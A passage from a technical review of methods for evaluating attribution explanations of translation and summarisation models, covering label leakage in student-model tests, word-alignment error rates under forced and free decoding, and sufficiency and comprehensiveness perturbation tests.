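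Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, proved a similar distinction for classifiers. If an explanation method uses the true label, the features it selects can predict that label better than the complete input does, because the method can hide evidence against the label. In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, but leaving out "denies" from "denies chest pain" could make the chance look like 80%. A method that uses the model's predicted label cannot beat the complete input on average, because the prediction is computed from the input. It can still make the predicted label look too likely in individual cases. In tests on heart traces, retinal images and hospital notes, many methods that used the true label selected a few features that gave better predictions than all the features together. The parallel with translation is loose, since the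 student always receives the complete source sentence.

An earlier version of the translation experiment contains more direct evidence. In *Quantifying the Overlap*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025) tested attention, value zeroing and saliency with 200,000 sentence pairs in each of four language pairs. They reduced each method's map to zeros and ones by keeping only the strongest link in each row, and multiplied it into the encoder's attention. Then they replaced the maps with tables that have a 1 wherever a source word and a reference word are the same part of speech.

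| Language pair | No map | Best attribution map | Part-of-speech table |
|---|---|---|---|
| French–English | 28.79 | 40.00 (attention) | 43.46 |
| Spanish–Italian | 29.05 | 38.40 (value zeroing) | 40.57 |
| German–English | 16.85 | 23.69 (value zeroing) | 21.05 |
| English–Danish | 13.93 | 38.67 (attention) | 21.94 |

The part-of-speech tables don't use the explained model, so they cannot be faithful to it. They still beat the baseline in all four language pairs and the best attribution map in two. A column that marks all the nouns in the source reveals to the student that the target has a noun at that position. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the tables can have several ones per row and the attribution maps only one. But it shows that a large BLEU gain can come entirely from information about the reference.

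In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with language models that try to predict a classifier's output. To stop these models from solving the task themselves, the evaluator replaces class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues added an explanation that only named the predicted class, which reveals what each label stands for, and it outperformed every other concept-based explanation.

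Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe their test as an oracle setting, in which the explanation may depend on the true target. They ask readers to treat the BLEU scores as relative indicators of explanation quality, not as ordinary translation results. This defence works if every map leaks the same amount of information about the target, because the leak then cancels out of any comparison, but the part-of-speech tables suggest that the amount varies. They leak far more than tables of matching named entities, which the 2025 study also tried and which lowered the score in every language pair. A method could therefore score higher because its maps describe the target in a form the student can easily use, whether or not they describe how the explained model works.

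The 2026 study also trained control students with random maps and with nearly diagonal ones. With multiplication and reference targets, random maps lowered BLEU by 2.1 to 2.9 and diagonal maps by 2.9 to 4.2. So the gains don't come from adding any matrix at all, or from a hint that translations roughly follow source order. But these controls cannot rule out the leak, because neither kind of map contains information about the wording of a particular target.

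A better control would use maps from the wrong model. Hong and Roth (2026) used a similar control for question answering in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. A language model predicted another model's answer to a follow-up question, with or without seeing that model's step-by-step reasoning about an earlier question. Llama's reasoning improved exact-match accuracy by 24.0 points for predicting Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for predicting other models' answers, so about three quarters of the benefit came from information about the task. In translation, the equivalent test would compute mBART's maps for Marian-MT's translations and measure how much of the gain remains. Nourbakhsh and colleagues do not report such a test.

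Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained a separate network, the Attributor, to reconstruct each method's maps from the source and target sentences. The methods whose maps it reconstructed best also helped the student most. Across methods, the student's BLEU correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with the share of the three top-scoring source tokens that the Attributor identified correctly. They conclude that the student benefits from maps that a transformer can imitate. The result is also consistent with the leak, because the Attributor reconstructs maps without access to the explained model. The most useful maps are largely predictable from the two sentences alone, although the Attributor may have learned some of the explained model's behavior from its training examples.

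Withholding the explanations at test time prevents the leak. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), whose framework Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues let the student use explanations only during training. They confirmed that this prevents the leak by using a deliberately trivial explanation, which highlights the first tenth of a film review if the explained model called it positive and the next tenth if it called it negative. This explanation would get a perfect score if the student also saw it at test time. Instead, a student trained with it on 1,000 reviews matched the explained model 82.8% of the time, compared with 91.5% with no explanation and 93.9% with attention. Attention ranked first for both of the BERT-based students they tried. Its strong results in the translation study are therefore not necessarily due to the leak, though classifying reviews is a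 much simpler task than translation.

The two kinds of test may not agree. Hong and Roth also trained students as Pruthi and colleagues did, and compared the gains with those they had measured when the explanation was available at prediction time. The two sets of gains had a clear positive correlation for step-by-step reasoning, but a weak or negative one for attribution scores turned into sentences. These correlations rest on very few data points, since there were only three explained models.

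### When the student leaves the target sentence

The decoder uses cross-attention to draw on the source as it generates each word. Adding attribution maps there rarely helped and often did harm, even though it seems the natural place for them, since cross-attention also relates target positions to source words. On references with multiplication, the largest gain was 4.7 BLEU, from integrated gradients on French–English. Attention maps, which were very useful in the encoder, lowered the score by 0.2 on German–English, 7.2 on French–English and 14.5 on Arabic–English.

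Nourbakhsh and colleagues hypothesize that the map and the student's output can become misaligned at test time, because the map belongs to one fixed target sentence while the student writes its own. Suppose the student receives the map for "I thought that would be the end of it" and has so far written "I thought it was". The natural next word is "finished", which requires the German *beendet*. But the fifth column of the map belongs to "be", and probably points to *wäre*. The column for "end", which would point to *beendet*, comes two positions later. This never happens during training, because teacher forcing keeps the prefix and the map aligned.

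This is a form of exposure bias, and training and testing on the same kind of target does not remove it. The encoder is less affected because it processes the map once, before the student generates any output, so no column has to match a particular step. This is also why the leak is so effective there, because the encoder can pass on information about the whole target from the start.

The Arabic results fit the hypothesis poorly. The Arabic–English student had the highest baseline on references, 40.68 BLEU, so its outputs presumably differed least from them, and it should have lost the least BLEU. But six of the eight methods lost between 11 and 15 BLEU with multiplication. When the maps replaced the cross-attention scores, those six scored between 13.7 and 14.5 BLEU, while saliency and value zeroing stayed near 40. Methods as different as attention and DeepLIFT would be unlikely to score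 so similarly if the content of their maps caused the drop, so there may have been a separate problem in training.

Forced scoring could settle whether the hypothesis is right. The evaluator would supply the target's own prefix and measure the probability that the student gives to each target word, so every column would match its position. If the hypothesis is right, the harm should then largely disappear. The harm should also be smaller on generated targets, which the student follows more closely, but Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested cross-attention only with references.

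## Testing explanations against word alignments under forced and free decoding

Proxies and students both require a second model. An older test instead compares explanations with word alignments, in which bilingual annotators mark the source word that each target word translates. The explanation method does well if it gives its highest score to the same source word. Annotators work on existing human translations, so their alignments cover the reference and not the model's output. An evaluator therefore has to either explain the model's predictions on the reference or get alignments for its output another way.

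### Alignment error rate

Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2020), in *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++*, describe alignment error rate (AER) as the most commonly used measure of agreement between automatic and human alignments. The evaluator first turns the scores into links, usually by linking each target word to its highest-scoring source word. Call this set of links $A$. The annotators provide a set $S$ of sure links and a larger set $P$, which contains $S$ plus any links they consider possible but debatable. Then

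$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

An AER of zero means full agreement. For "The teacher loses her job" and "De leraar verliest zijn baan", an annotator would link the words in order, which gives five sure links. Suppose an explanation method finds four of them but links *zijn* ("his") to "teacher" instead of "her". Its AER is 1 − (4 + 4)/(5 + 5) = 0.20, or 20%. If the annotator had also marked the link between *zijn* and "teacher" as possible, because the pronoun refers to the teacher, the AER would be 1 − (4 + 5)/(5 + 5) = 0.10.

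But the model may have written *zijn* because it associates teachers with men. In that case, an explanation that points to "teacher" is faithful, and AER counts it as an error. AER therefore measures what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

AER also ignores the prefix. *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "Zheng He is a world famous navigator", translated from Chinese, where "a" has no Chinese counterpart. For "a", prediction difference gave the word for "navigator" the highest score of any source word, but it gave "is" in the prefix a higher score. By this measure, about 30% of target words depended more on a prefix word than on any source word. On Chinese–English, the AER of prediction difference was 63.3% for those words and 33.0% for the rest.

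Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found a case where incorrect alignment links reflect how the model works. Their German–English Transformer often put most of its attention on the source's full stop or end marker. The vectors that attention reads from these tokens were close to zero, so the decoder received almost nothing from the source and relied on the prefix. The kinds of error they traced to this pattern made up 60.6% of all alignment errors in the best layer. Masking the attention on these tokens lowered the alignment error rate (AER) from 47.7% to 39.3%, but it also removed evidence of how the model was working.

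### The two protocols

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, a paper by Koehn and Knowles (2017), had already compared attention with automatic alignments of a model's own output. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, ran tests on both the reference and the model's output:

- In forced decoding, the model receives the reference prefix at every position, and the evaluator explains the reference word. The links come from human annotators.
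- In free decoding, the model writes its own translation, and the evaluator explains the words in it. The links come from fast-align, a statistical alignment tool. Links that it finds in both directions, source to target and target to source, count as sure, and the others as possible.

Forced decoding thus corresponds to the gold-reference condition, because it uses reference prefixes and explains the reference word. Free decoding corresponds to the free-running condition. Neither matches the teacher-forced condition, because annotators don't align the separate predictions a model makes after each reference prefix.

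Ding and colleagues note that forced decoding may make the model predict words it considers unlikely, which makes the alignments noisy. Free decoding avoids this, they add, but has no human-made alignments to compare with. They would have preferred human alignments of the model's output, but these were too expensive.

They trained on 1.9 million German–English, 1.1 million French–English and 0.4 million Romanian–English sentence pairs, and translated in both directions. The human-aligned test sets had 508, 447 and 248 pairs. For each direction they trained a convolutional network, a recurrent network and a Transformer. They compared attention, the gradient norm and the weighted gradient, each with and without smoothing, which averages the scores over 30 copies of the input with random noise added to the word embeddings. The German-to-English AERs, in per cent, were:

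| Method | Convolutional, forced | Convolutional, free | Recurrent, forced | Recurrent, free | Transformer, forced | Transformer, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 38.5 | 27.4 | 42.8 | 33.6 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| Attention, smoothed | 40.2 | 29.4 | 47.3 | 38.2 | 55.8 | 51.4 |
| Gradient norm | 39.0 | 29.3 | 41.0 | 34.1 | 51.1 | 49.9 |
| Gradient norm, smoothed | 40.7 | 31.2 | 39.4 | 30.8 | 36.4 | 27.8 |
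| Weighted gradient | 33.1 | 18.2 | 47.5 | 35.9 | 77.7 | 76.7 |
| Weighted gradient, smoothed | 27.3 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 20.5 | 36.4 | 26.6 |

Free decoding gave a lower AER in 99 of the 108 comparisons across all models, methods and directions. The nine exceptions all involve French. Ding and colleagues suggest that the model behaves less noisily on output it is confident in, and that its translations are more literal and so easier to align. To check the first idea, they measured the entropy of the scores over the source words, which doesn't require a reference alignment. Entropy was lower in free decoding for every German–English setting, but only by 0.01 to 0.11, from values between 1.36 and 2.89. This agrees with Voita and colleagues' finding that relevance is more concentrated after a model's own prefix, but such a small change probably explains little of the fall in AER.

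The ranking changes much less than the scores. The same method comes first under both protocols in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and direction. The other two are Transformers on which the smoothed gradient norm and smoothed weighted gradient are nearly equal. On German to English a tie becomes a win for the weighted gradient, and on French to English the two swap places. Of the 270 pairwise comparisons among the six methods, 17 reverse.

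One of these reversals is small but systematic. For the recurrent model, the unsmoothed gradient norm beats unsmoothed attention in all six directions under forced decoding, but loses to it in five of them under free decoding, by at most 1.4 points. Someone who tested only these two methods could therefore find either one better, depending on the decoding protocol.

The free-decoding results also depend on fast-align's accuracy. On the human-aligned German-to-English data, its AER was 28.4%, slightly worse than the 27.3% of the best explanation method on the convolutional model. Treating only two-way links as sure should remove many of its mistakes, but an explanation method can still be marked down in free decoding for a correct alignment where fast-align is wrong.

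Xintong Li and colleagues collected human word alignments for a six-layer Transformer's English translations of 200 Chinese sentences. They compared prediction difference with fast-align and with an alignment model trained on the Transformer's internal representations, using fast-align's links as labels.

| Text aligned | Prediction difference | Trained alignment model | fast-align |
|---|---|---|---|
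| Reference | 41.8 | 38.9 | 36.6 |
| Model's own output | 20.4 | 29.8 | 25.2 |

Prediction difference ranked last under forced decoding and first under free decoding. The texts and alignments differ between the two rows, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but the order within each row is informative. The result covers one model and a small sample, and only prediction difference is an explanation method in the usual sense. The result suggests that forced decoding can understate how well a method explains what the model actually writes.

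### Explaining a word the model would not have chosen

Ding and colleagues also object to attention on principle, because the model computes its attention weights before it chooses the output word. For example, the German sentence "Leider kam er zu spät" could become "Unfortunately, he came too late" or "He unfortunately came too late". The first word comes from *leider* in one version and from *er* in the other. Attention gives a single set of weights for the first position, so its top source word can't be right for both.

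A gradient can differ between the two words, but how much this helps depends on what the method does with the sign. If "Unfortunately" and "He" were the only possible first words, their probabilities would sum to 1, and any change that raised one would lower the other by the same amount:

$$g(w, \text{Unfortunately}) = -g(w, \text{He})$$

The weighted gradient would then have opposite signs for the two words, and could favour *leider* for one and *er* for the other. The gradient norm would be identical for both, so here it has the same limitation as attention. Ding and colleagues similarly criticise the gradient norm for measuring how much a source word matters but not in which direction. In one of their examples, the gradient norm gave *nur* ("only") a high score for the output word "should", while the weighted gradient was strongly negative.

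Now suppose that the reference begins with "Unfortunately" but the model prefers "He". Under forced decoding, attention on *er* may be a good account of the model's preference, yet AER counts it as an error. A weighted gradient or prediction difference for "Unfortunately" shows which source words make that word more or less probable. This can be faithful to the model, but it doesn't explain a choice that the model made. Prediction difference also has a narrow range of positive scores here, since no source word can score higher than the probability of the explained token.

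Xintong Li and colleagues found that AER generally fell as the model's probability for the reference word rose. They also found that the model's top prediction differed from the reference at 49% of Chinese–English positions where prediction difference gave a wrong link, compared with 35% where the link was right. They read this as a sign that bad alignment leads to translation errors. But links could equally be worse because the model gave the reference word a low probability, or unusual wordings could be hard both to predict and to align.

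The objection about the timing of attention is sound, but something else must account for most of the gap between attention's high AER and that of the smoothed weighted gradient. If timing were the main cause, the gap should narrow in free decoding, where the output word is usually the model's top choice. Averaged over the six directions in Ding and colleagues' results, it narrows only from 9.2 to 8.9 points for the recurrent model. It widens from 7.2 to 10.0 for the convolutional model and from 15.7 to 20.3 for the Transformer. The choice of layer is a likely explanation for the Transformer's gap, since Ding and colleagues used the last layer. In Xintong Li and colleagues' German–English Transformer, attention had an AER of 54.0% in the fourth layer and 94.0% in the sixth.

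Two remedies for the timing problem improve AER but make the weights less reliable as an explanation of the model's prediction. Zenkel and colleagues adjust the attention weights in an added alignment layer to maximize the reference word's probability. The adjusted weights show what attention would best support the word, which may not be what the model attended to. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, read the weights one step later, when the word is part of the decoder's input. This lowered the German-to-English AER from 33.3% to 20.9%. But weights computed after the model has received a word can't have influenced its prediction of that word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà therefore used the earlier step in their analysis, despite its higher AER.

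### AER compared with proxy fidelity

Li and colleagues compared their proxy metric with AER on three tasks. The proxy ranking was the same on all three, and the columns below follow it, so AER should rise from left to right if the two measures agree.

| Task | Prediction difference | Gradient norm | Attention | Weighted gradient | Target words with no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT Chinese–English | 50.6 | 52.9 | 55.0 | 79.2 | 7.8% |
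| WMT Chinese–English | 32.7 | 49.3 | 42.1 | 79.2 | 4.7% |
| WMT German–English | 34.1 | 48.1 | 48.7 | 73.5 | 9.2% |

AER and proxy perplexity give different rankings on WMT Chinese–English, where attention has a lower AER than the gradient norm but a worse proxy perplexity, 27.3 against 16.5. The best and worst methods are the same under both measures everywhere. For German–English, the agreement on the middle two methods is weak because their AERs differ by only 0.6 points.

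Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the measures' different aims, since one reflects human judgement and the other the model's behaviour. But the measures differ in two other ways. The proxy receives a prefix word as well as a source word, and its label is the model's top prediction, whereas the human links belong to reference words. An evaluator could remove the second difference by computing both scores only at positions where the top prediction is the reference word.

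The last column shows the share of target words that annotators did not link to anything. Li and colleagues' AER skips these words. In "The airfields were crowded with airplanes as a result of many flight delays", for example, the words "as a result of" have no counterpart in the Chinese source. If an evaluator included such words in the AER formula, any link from them would count as an error, whatever the model had relied on. The proxy metric can still test explanations of them.

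The weighted gradient ranked last, but Li and colleagues used it without smoothing. Their AER of 73.5% on German–English is close to the 77.7% that Ding and colleagues measured for the unsmoothed method on a Transformer. Smoothing reduced Ding and colleagues' figure to 36.4%. The method's very poor proxy perplexities may therefore come largely from noisy gradients, and a smoothed version could do much better.

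### Alignment in recent evaluations

Ding and colleagues themselves advised against using word alignment to benchmark explanation methods, because they could not tell whether an error came from the model, the explanation method or the ambiguity of alignment. They suggested simpler tasks with a clear right answer, such as subject–verb agreement. Nourbakhsh and colleagues likewise treat alignment as a stand-in for plausibility and evaluate their eight methods by the student's BLEU instead.

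AER is still used to test alignment tools. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) reports it for sentence encoders on 14 language pairs, and *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) uses it to compare two aligners on a regional language of Italy. These evaluations align two existing sentences without generating a translation, so they involve no choice between forced and free decoding. AER can be misleading even for testing aligners. *TransAlign* (2025), which builds an aligner from a translation model's encoder, found that alignment scores may not reflect how useful an aligner is for transferring word labels across languages. AER weighs every word equally, while the labels mostly concern a small set of content words.

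## Perturbation tests: scoring the old output or generating a new one

Perturbation tests evaluate an explanation by changing the input and measuring the effect on the explained model's output. They need no human alignments or second trained model, and are now common for generated text. The evaluator deletes the words that the explanation marks as important, or all the others, and runs the model again. In forced scoring, the evaluator keeps the old output fixed and measures how probable it still is. In regeneration, the model generates a new output, and the evaluator compares it with the old one. The two tests can rank explanation methods quite differently.

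### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The two standard measures come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. Let $S$ be the marked words, $x_S$ the input with only those words, and $x_{\setminus S}$ the input without them. If $F(x', y)$ measures how well the original output $y$ survives when the input is $x'$, then

$$\text{sufficiency} = F(x_S, y)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = F(x, y) - F(x_{\setminus S}, y)$$

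An explanation is sufficient if the marked words alone preserve the output, and comprehensive if removing them destroys it. Some papers report the score after removal, $F(x_{\setminus S}, y)$, as comprehensiveness, in which case lower is better. An explanation can have one property without the other. For example, if an article states a fact twice, either sentence is sufficient for the summary, but deleting one of them may change nothing.

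In forced scoring, $F$ is usually the average log-probability of the $\ell$ words in the old output:

$$F(x', y) = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x')$$

Scoring the old output with the original input is the free-running condition. When the input changes to $x'$, the model still receives a prefix it generated from the original input and might never have generated from $x'$. The old output is then a fixed text from another source, much like a human reference. Generating a new output avoids this problem, but words at the same position in the two outputs may no longer correspond, so the evaluator needs a measure that compares whole texts.

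Suppose a model receives the article "The city's mayor has quit. The mayor stepped down on Monday after a critical audit" and writes the summary "The mayor quit on Monday". An explanation marks the first sentence, so the evaluator deletes it. The probability of "quit" falls from 0.60 to 0.03, because the article no longer contains that word, and the other four words keep their probabilities. Under forced scoring, the old summary is 20 times less probable, a loss of 3.0 nats, or 0.6 nats per word. But when the model writes a new summary from the shortened article, it produces "The mayor stepped down on Monday", which means the same thing.

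The explanation therefore scores high on comprehensiveness under forced scoring, but almost zero under regeneration with a measure of meaning. Both results are right, because the first sentence explains why the model chose the word "quit", but the model could have reported the news without that sentence.

The forced score can also barely change when the generated output does. In the Dutch translation from the Inseq paper, *leraar* ("male teacher") had a probability of 0.28. If *lerares* ("female teacher") had 0.27, and deleting a word lowered *leraar* to 0.26, the forced score would fall by only 0.07 nats at *leraar*, or 0.015 on average over the sentence. But a greedy decoder would now choose *lerares* and might then write *haar* ("her") instead of *zijn* ("his").

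### Erasure at each decoding step

A simpler test is to keep the prefix fixed and check only whether the next word changes. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, applied it to recurrent translation models with a single set of attention weights. They left the source sentence unchanged and altered the weights in three ways: setting the largest to zero, making them all equal, and shuffling them repeatedly until the output changed. Their score is the share of output words that change. They count words produced "during inference", which implies that the model generated the prefix itself.

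On Czech–English, 78% of content words changed under all three tests, but only 33% of function words did. The German–English figures were 76% and 32%. Moradi and colleagues explain that the model produces function words mostly from the target side, so attention to the source has little influence on them. For those words, a map of source attention can't show what the model relied on. Reference prefixes would probably lower the percentages, since Voita and colleagues found that translation models rely less on the source when the prefix comes from a human translation than when they generated it themselves.

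Moradi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to give the original word a low probability whenever the attention weights were wrong. Changing the model in this way made attention a better explanation: the Czech–English shares rose to 89% for content words and 82% for function words, and translation quality improved slightly. Training the model to concentrate its attention on fewer words instead lowered the share for content words to 73%.

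For summarisation, Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, removed the article itself. They first ran BART, a pretrained model fine-tuned for summarisation, on the complete article. They then used its summary as the prefix, without any human reference, and compared the next-word probabilities with and without the article. Their distance between two distributions is

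$$D(P, Q) = \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no words in common. They made the same comparison with a BART language model that had no training in summarisation.

For 69.6% of words on XSum, a collection of news articles, neither model could approximate the full summariser's prediction without the article. For 17.6% of words, both came close, with a distance below 0.5. In a summary about London's mayoral election, the language model alone gave "Khan" a probability of 0.99 after "Sadiq", the same as the full summariser. It gave "Cameron" only 0.01 after "David", while the full summariser gave it 0.99.

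In forced scoring, "Sadiq" is already in the prefix when the model scores "Khan", so deleting text from the article is unlikely to lower the probability of "Khan" by much, whichever words an explanation method marks. Words like this dilute the differences between methods when scores are averaged over the whole output. But "Sadiq" is only in the prefix because the article mentions him. Forced scoring detects that dependence at "Sadiq" but not at "Khan". If the output is regenerated, deleting the relevant sentences could remove both names. Forced scoring therefore measures the direct effect of the input on each word, given the old prefix. Regeneration also includes effects that pass through earlier words.

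Xu and Durrett also gave the summariser one sentence of the article at a time. For half of the words on XSum, the best single sentence gave the model's chosen word a probability of at least 0.96. They call such a sentence sufficient but perhaps not necessary.

### Turning a new text into a number

Regeneration needs a measure that scores the difference between two texts. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compared several such measures with forced log-probability. Their framework, MExGen, removes parts of the input and builds an explanation from the scored effects on the output. It needs a measure both to produce the explanation and to test it.

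Two of the measures for new text are embedding-based similarity scores. One compares a single vector for each text, and the other, BERTScore, matches their words. A third measure uses an entailment model. The last two, BARTScore and the closely related SUMM, measure how probable the old output is under an auxiliary model that takes the new output as input. Both are forced scores, but of a different model with a different input. SUMM reproduces a procedure from the SHAP software library, where the relevant code is named TeacherForcing, so the term has another meaning there.

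Monteiro Paes and colleagues first checked whether the choice of measure changes the explanation. For summaries of XSum articles by DistilBART, a small summariser, rankings of input parts from any two text measures correlated at 0.68 to 0.95, but rankings from forced log-probability and a text measure correlated at only 0.43 to 0.58. On question answering with Flan-T5-Large, the corresponding ranges were 0.77 to 0.89 and 0.44 to 0.47. Paraphrasing probably explains part of the difference, and greedy decoding may also contribute. Deleting a minor phrase often leaves the output unchanged, so many phrases tie at zero on the text measures while their forced scores still differ slightly.

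Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the explanations by deleting the highest-ranked parts until 20% of the input was gone and measuring the area under the curve of the effect. Explanations generally did best on the measure used to build them. Those built from forced log-probability also did well on the other measures, so they recommend log-probabilities where they are available, though many commercial models return only text. They also surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners, which tests plausibility rather than fidelity. In that survey, 57% thought the explanations built with BERTScore were more faithful, and 35% thought those built with log-probability were.

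The results for Granite-3.3, an 8-billion-parameter model, show how the methods rank in each test. Leave-one-out deletes one part at a time. C-LIME fits a linear model to the effects of deleting a few parts together, and L-SHAP averages a part's effect over deletions of its neighbours. Self-explanation prompts the model to rank the parts itself. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | Measure | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | Self-explanation |
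|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Forced log-probability | 18.9 | 19.0 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSum | BARTScore of new summary | 15.4 | 14.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Forced log-probability | 17.3 | 17.4 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | BARTScore of new summary | 11.9 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.9 |

Self-explanation ranks last in every row under both measures, but the size of its deficit varies. C-LIME scores about twice as high as self-explanation under forced scoring, but only 24% higher with BARTScore on XSum and 34% higher on CNN/Daily Mail. C-LIME and L-SHAP also swap ranks, though their difference under forced scoring is too small to matter. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the test measure, because the measure used to build the first three explanations changed with it. The self-explanation did not have the advantage of being built with the measure used to test it.

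### The same explanations under three measures

A study from August 2026 avoids this problem for several methods by scoring the same explanations in different ways. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, wanted to explain models that return only text, by finding the prompt sentences that most influenced a given output sentence. They trained a surrogate network to assign a number, called an energy, to pairs of prompts and responses. Training lowers the energy of real pairs from the explained model and raises it for mismatched ones. A second network, the interpreter, then learns to choose prompt sentences $S$ for a target output sentence $y_T$ by minimising

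$$E(x_S, y_T) - E(x_{\setminus S}, y_T) + \lambda |S|$$

where $|S|$ stands for the amount of text chosen and $\lambda$ is the price of choosing more. The chosen sentences should fit the output well and the remaining ones should fit it badly. After training, the interpreter needs no further access to the explained model.

The tests used WikiBio, where the explained model receives a list of facts and writes a biography from them. Rezaee and colleagues report sufficiency minus comprehensiveness, with comprehensiveness defined as what survives the deletion, so a larger gap is better. They measured survival in three ways. An entailment model checks whether the new biography implies the old sentence, and cosine similarity finds the new sentence closest to it. Forced log-likelihood, $L$, is rescaled between an empty prompt and the complete one:

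$$F(x', y_T) = \frac{L(x', y_T) - L(\varnothing, y_T)}{L(x, y_T) - L(\varnothing, y_T)}$$

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off. The table gives the gaps for biographies by Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. String matching marks the facts whose wording resembles the output sentence, and LIME deletes random sets of facts and fits a linear model to the damage. The four rows below the interpreter are language models that received the prompt and output and scored the facts.

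| Method | Llama, entailment | Llama, cosine | Llama, forced | Gemma, entailment | Gemma, cosine | Gemma, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 | 0.180 | 0.247 | 0.725 |
| LIME | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 | 0.250 | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Energy-based interpreter | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 | 0.228 | 0.023 | 0.204 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 | 0.240 | 0.037 | 0.225 |
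| Gemma-2-9B | 0.083 | −0.015 | −0.056 | 0.289 | −0.065 | 0.014 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 | 0.143 | −0.074 | −0.077 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.050 | −0.010 | −0.064 | 0.168 | 0.029 | 0.006 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 | −0.283 | −0.152 | −0.130 |

String matching has by far the largest gap for both models under forced scoring, but it ranks sixth of eight for Llama under entailment. Gemma's explanations of its own biographies rank first under entailment and fifth under forced scoring. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.60 for Llama and 0.62 for Gemma.

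In this study, how the new text was compared with the old one mattered more than whether the model generated a new text. Cosine similarity and entailment both use regenerated text, but cosine similarity ranks the methods almost as forced scoring does, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.90. Its correlations with entailment are only 0.64 and 0.52.

Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the gold standard and attribute the high scores of string matching and LIME under the other measures to shared wording. This is partly right, because a forced score does reward an explanation for preserving exact words. But the model was instructed to write only from the listed facts, so a fact whose wording reappears in the output is very likely the one the model used. Rezaee and colleagues also use string matching as an approximate ground truth elsewhere in the paper. String matching's poor result under entailment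 could equally mean that the entailment measure is weak.

The measure may be flawed because it drops the "neutral" verdict and forces a choice between entailment and contradiction. If the evaluator deletes a person's birthplace and the new biography doesn't mention one, the biography neither implies nor contradicts the old sentence. The score then depends on which of two unsuitable verdicts the entailment model assigns the higher probability. This may partly explain why the biographies retained a score of 0.54 on Llama after the string-matched facts were deleted, compared with 0.20 under forced scoring. Another reason, according to Rezaee and colleagues, is that the model can fill in plausible text from memory.

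They used only entailment to test methods with access to the model's internals or probabilities, because they expected forced scoring to favour methods built from forced scores. A version of LIME built from forced scores still had the largest gap on Llama, at 0.149, compared with 0.131 for the version built from regenerated text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues similarly found that explanations built from log-probability also do well on other measures.

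### Unnatural inputs and fluent replacements

Both forced scoring and regeneration depend on how the model reacts to an input with pieces missing. The same problem affected the masked translation model in Li and colleagues' tests, and remove-and-retrain was meant to solve it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that the problem is worse for models trained to predict the next word. Models trained to fill in blanks, by contrast, have seen inputs with blanks during training.

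They used Gemma-2b, a small language model, to measure how often changed sentences from film reviews were abnormal, meaning less probable under the model than 99% of the original sentences. By this definition, about 1% of unchanged sentences are abnormal. The table gives the range over three explanation methods and, for fluent replacement, also over three editing models.

| What happens to the marked words | Model fine-tuned on the task | Instruction-tuned model |
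|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| An "unknown word" marker replaces them | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| A mask marker replaces them | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| The model cannot attend to them | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| An editing model writes fluent replacements | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to unusual text, so the low figures for the fine-tuned model don't mean that its inputs were natural. Most current language models serve many tasks without separate fine-tuning, so the last column is more relevant.

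Their remedy is to replace the marked words instead of deleting them. The evaluator blanks out the top 10% of words and asks the editing model to fill the gaps so that the sentence supports the explained model's second choice of label. If the explained model doesn't switch to that label, the evaluator blanks out another 10%, up to 50%. An explanation method scores better if fewer words have to change. With one of the editors, 33.5% of words had to change on the fine-tuned model when the gradient norm selected them, compared with 44.6% for random selection. On the instruction-tuned model, the two were much closer, at 41.4% and 44.8%. The three editors ranked the explanation methods similarly, whereas the other kinds of replacement often gave conflicting rankings on the instruction-tuned model.

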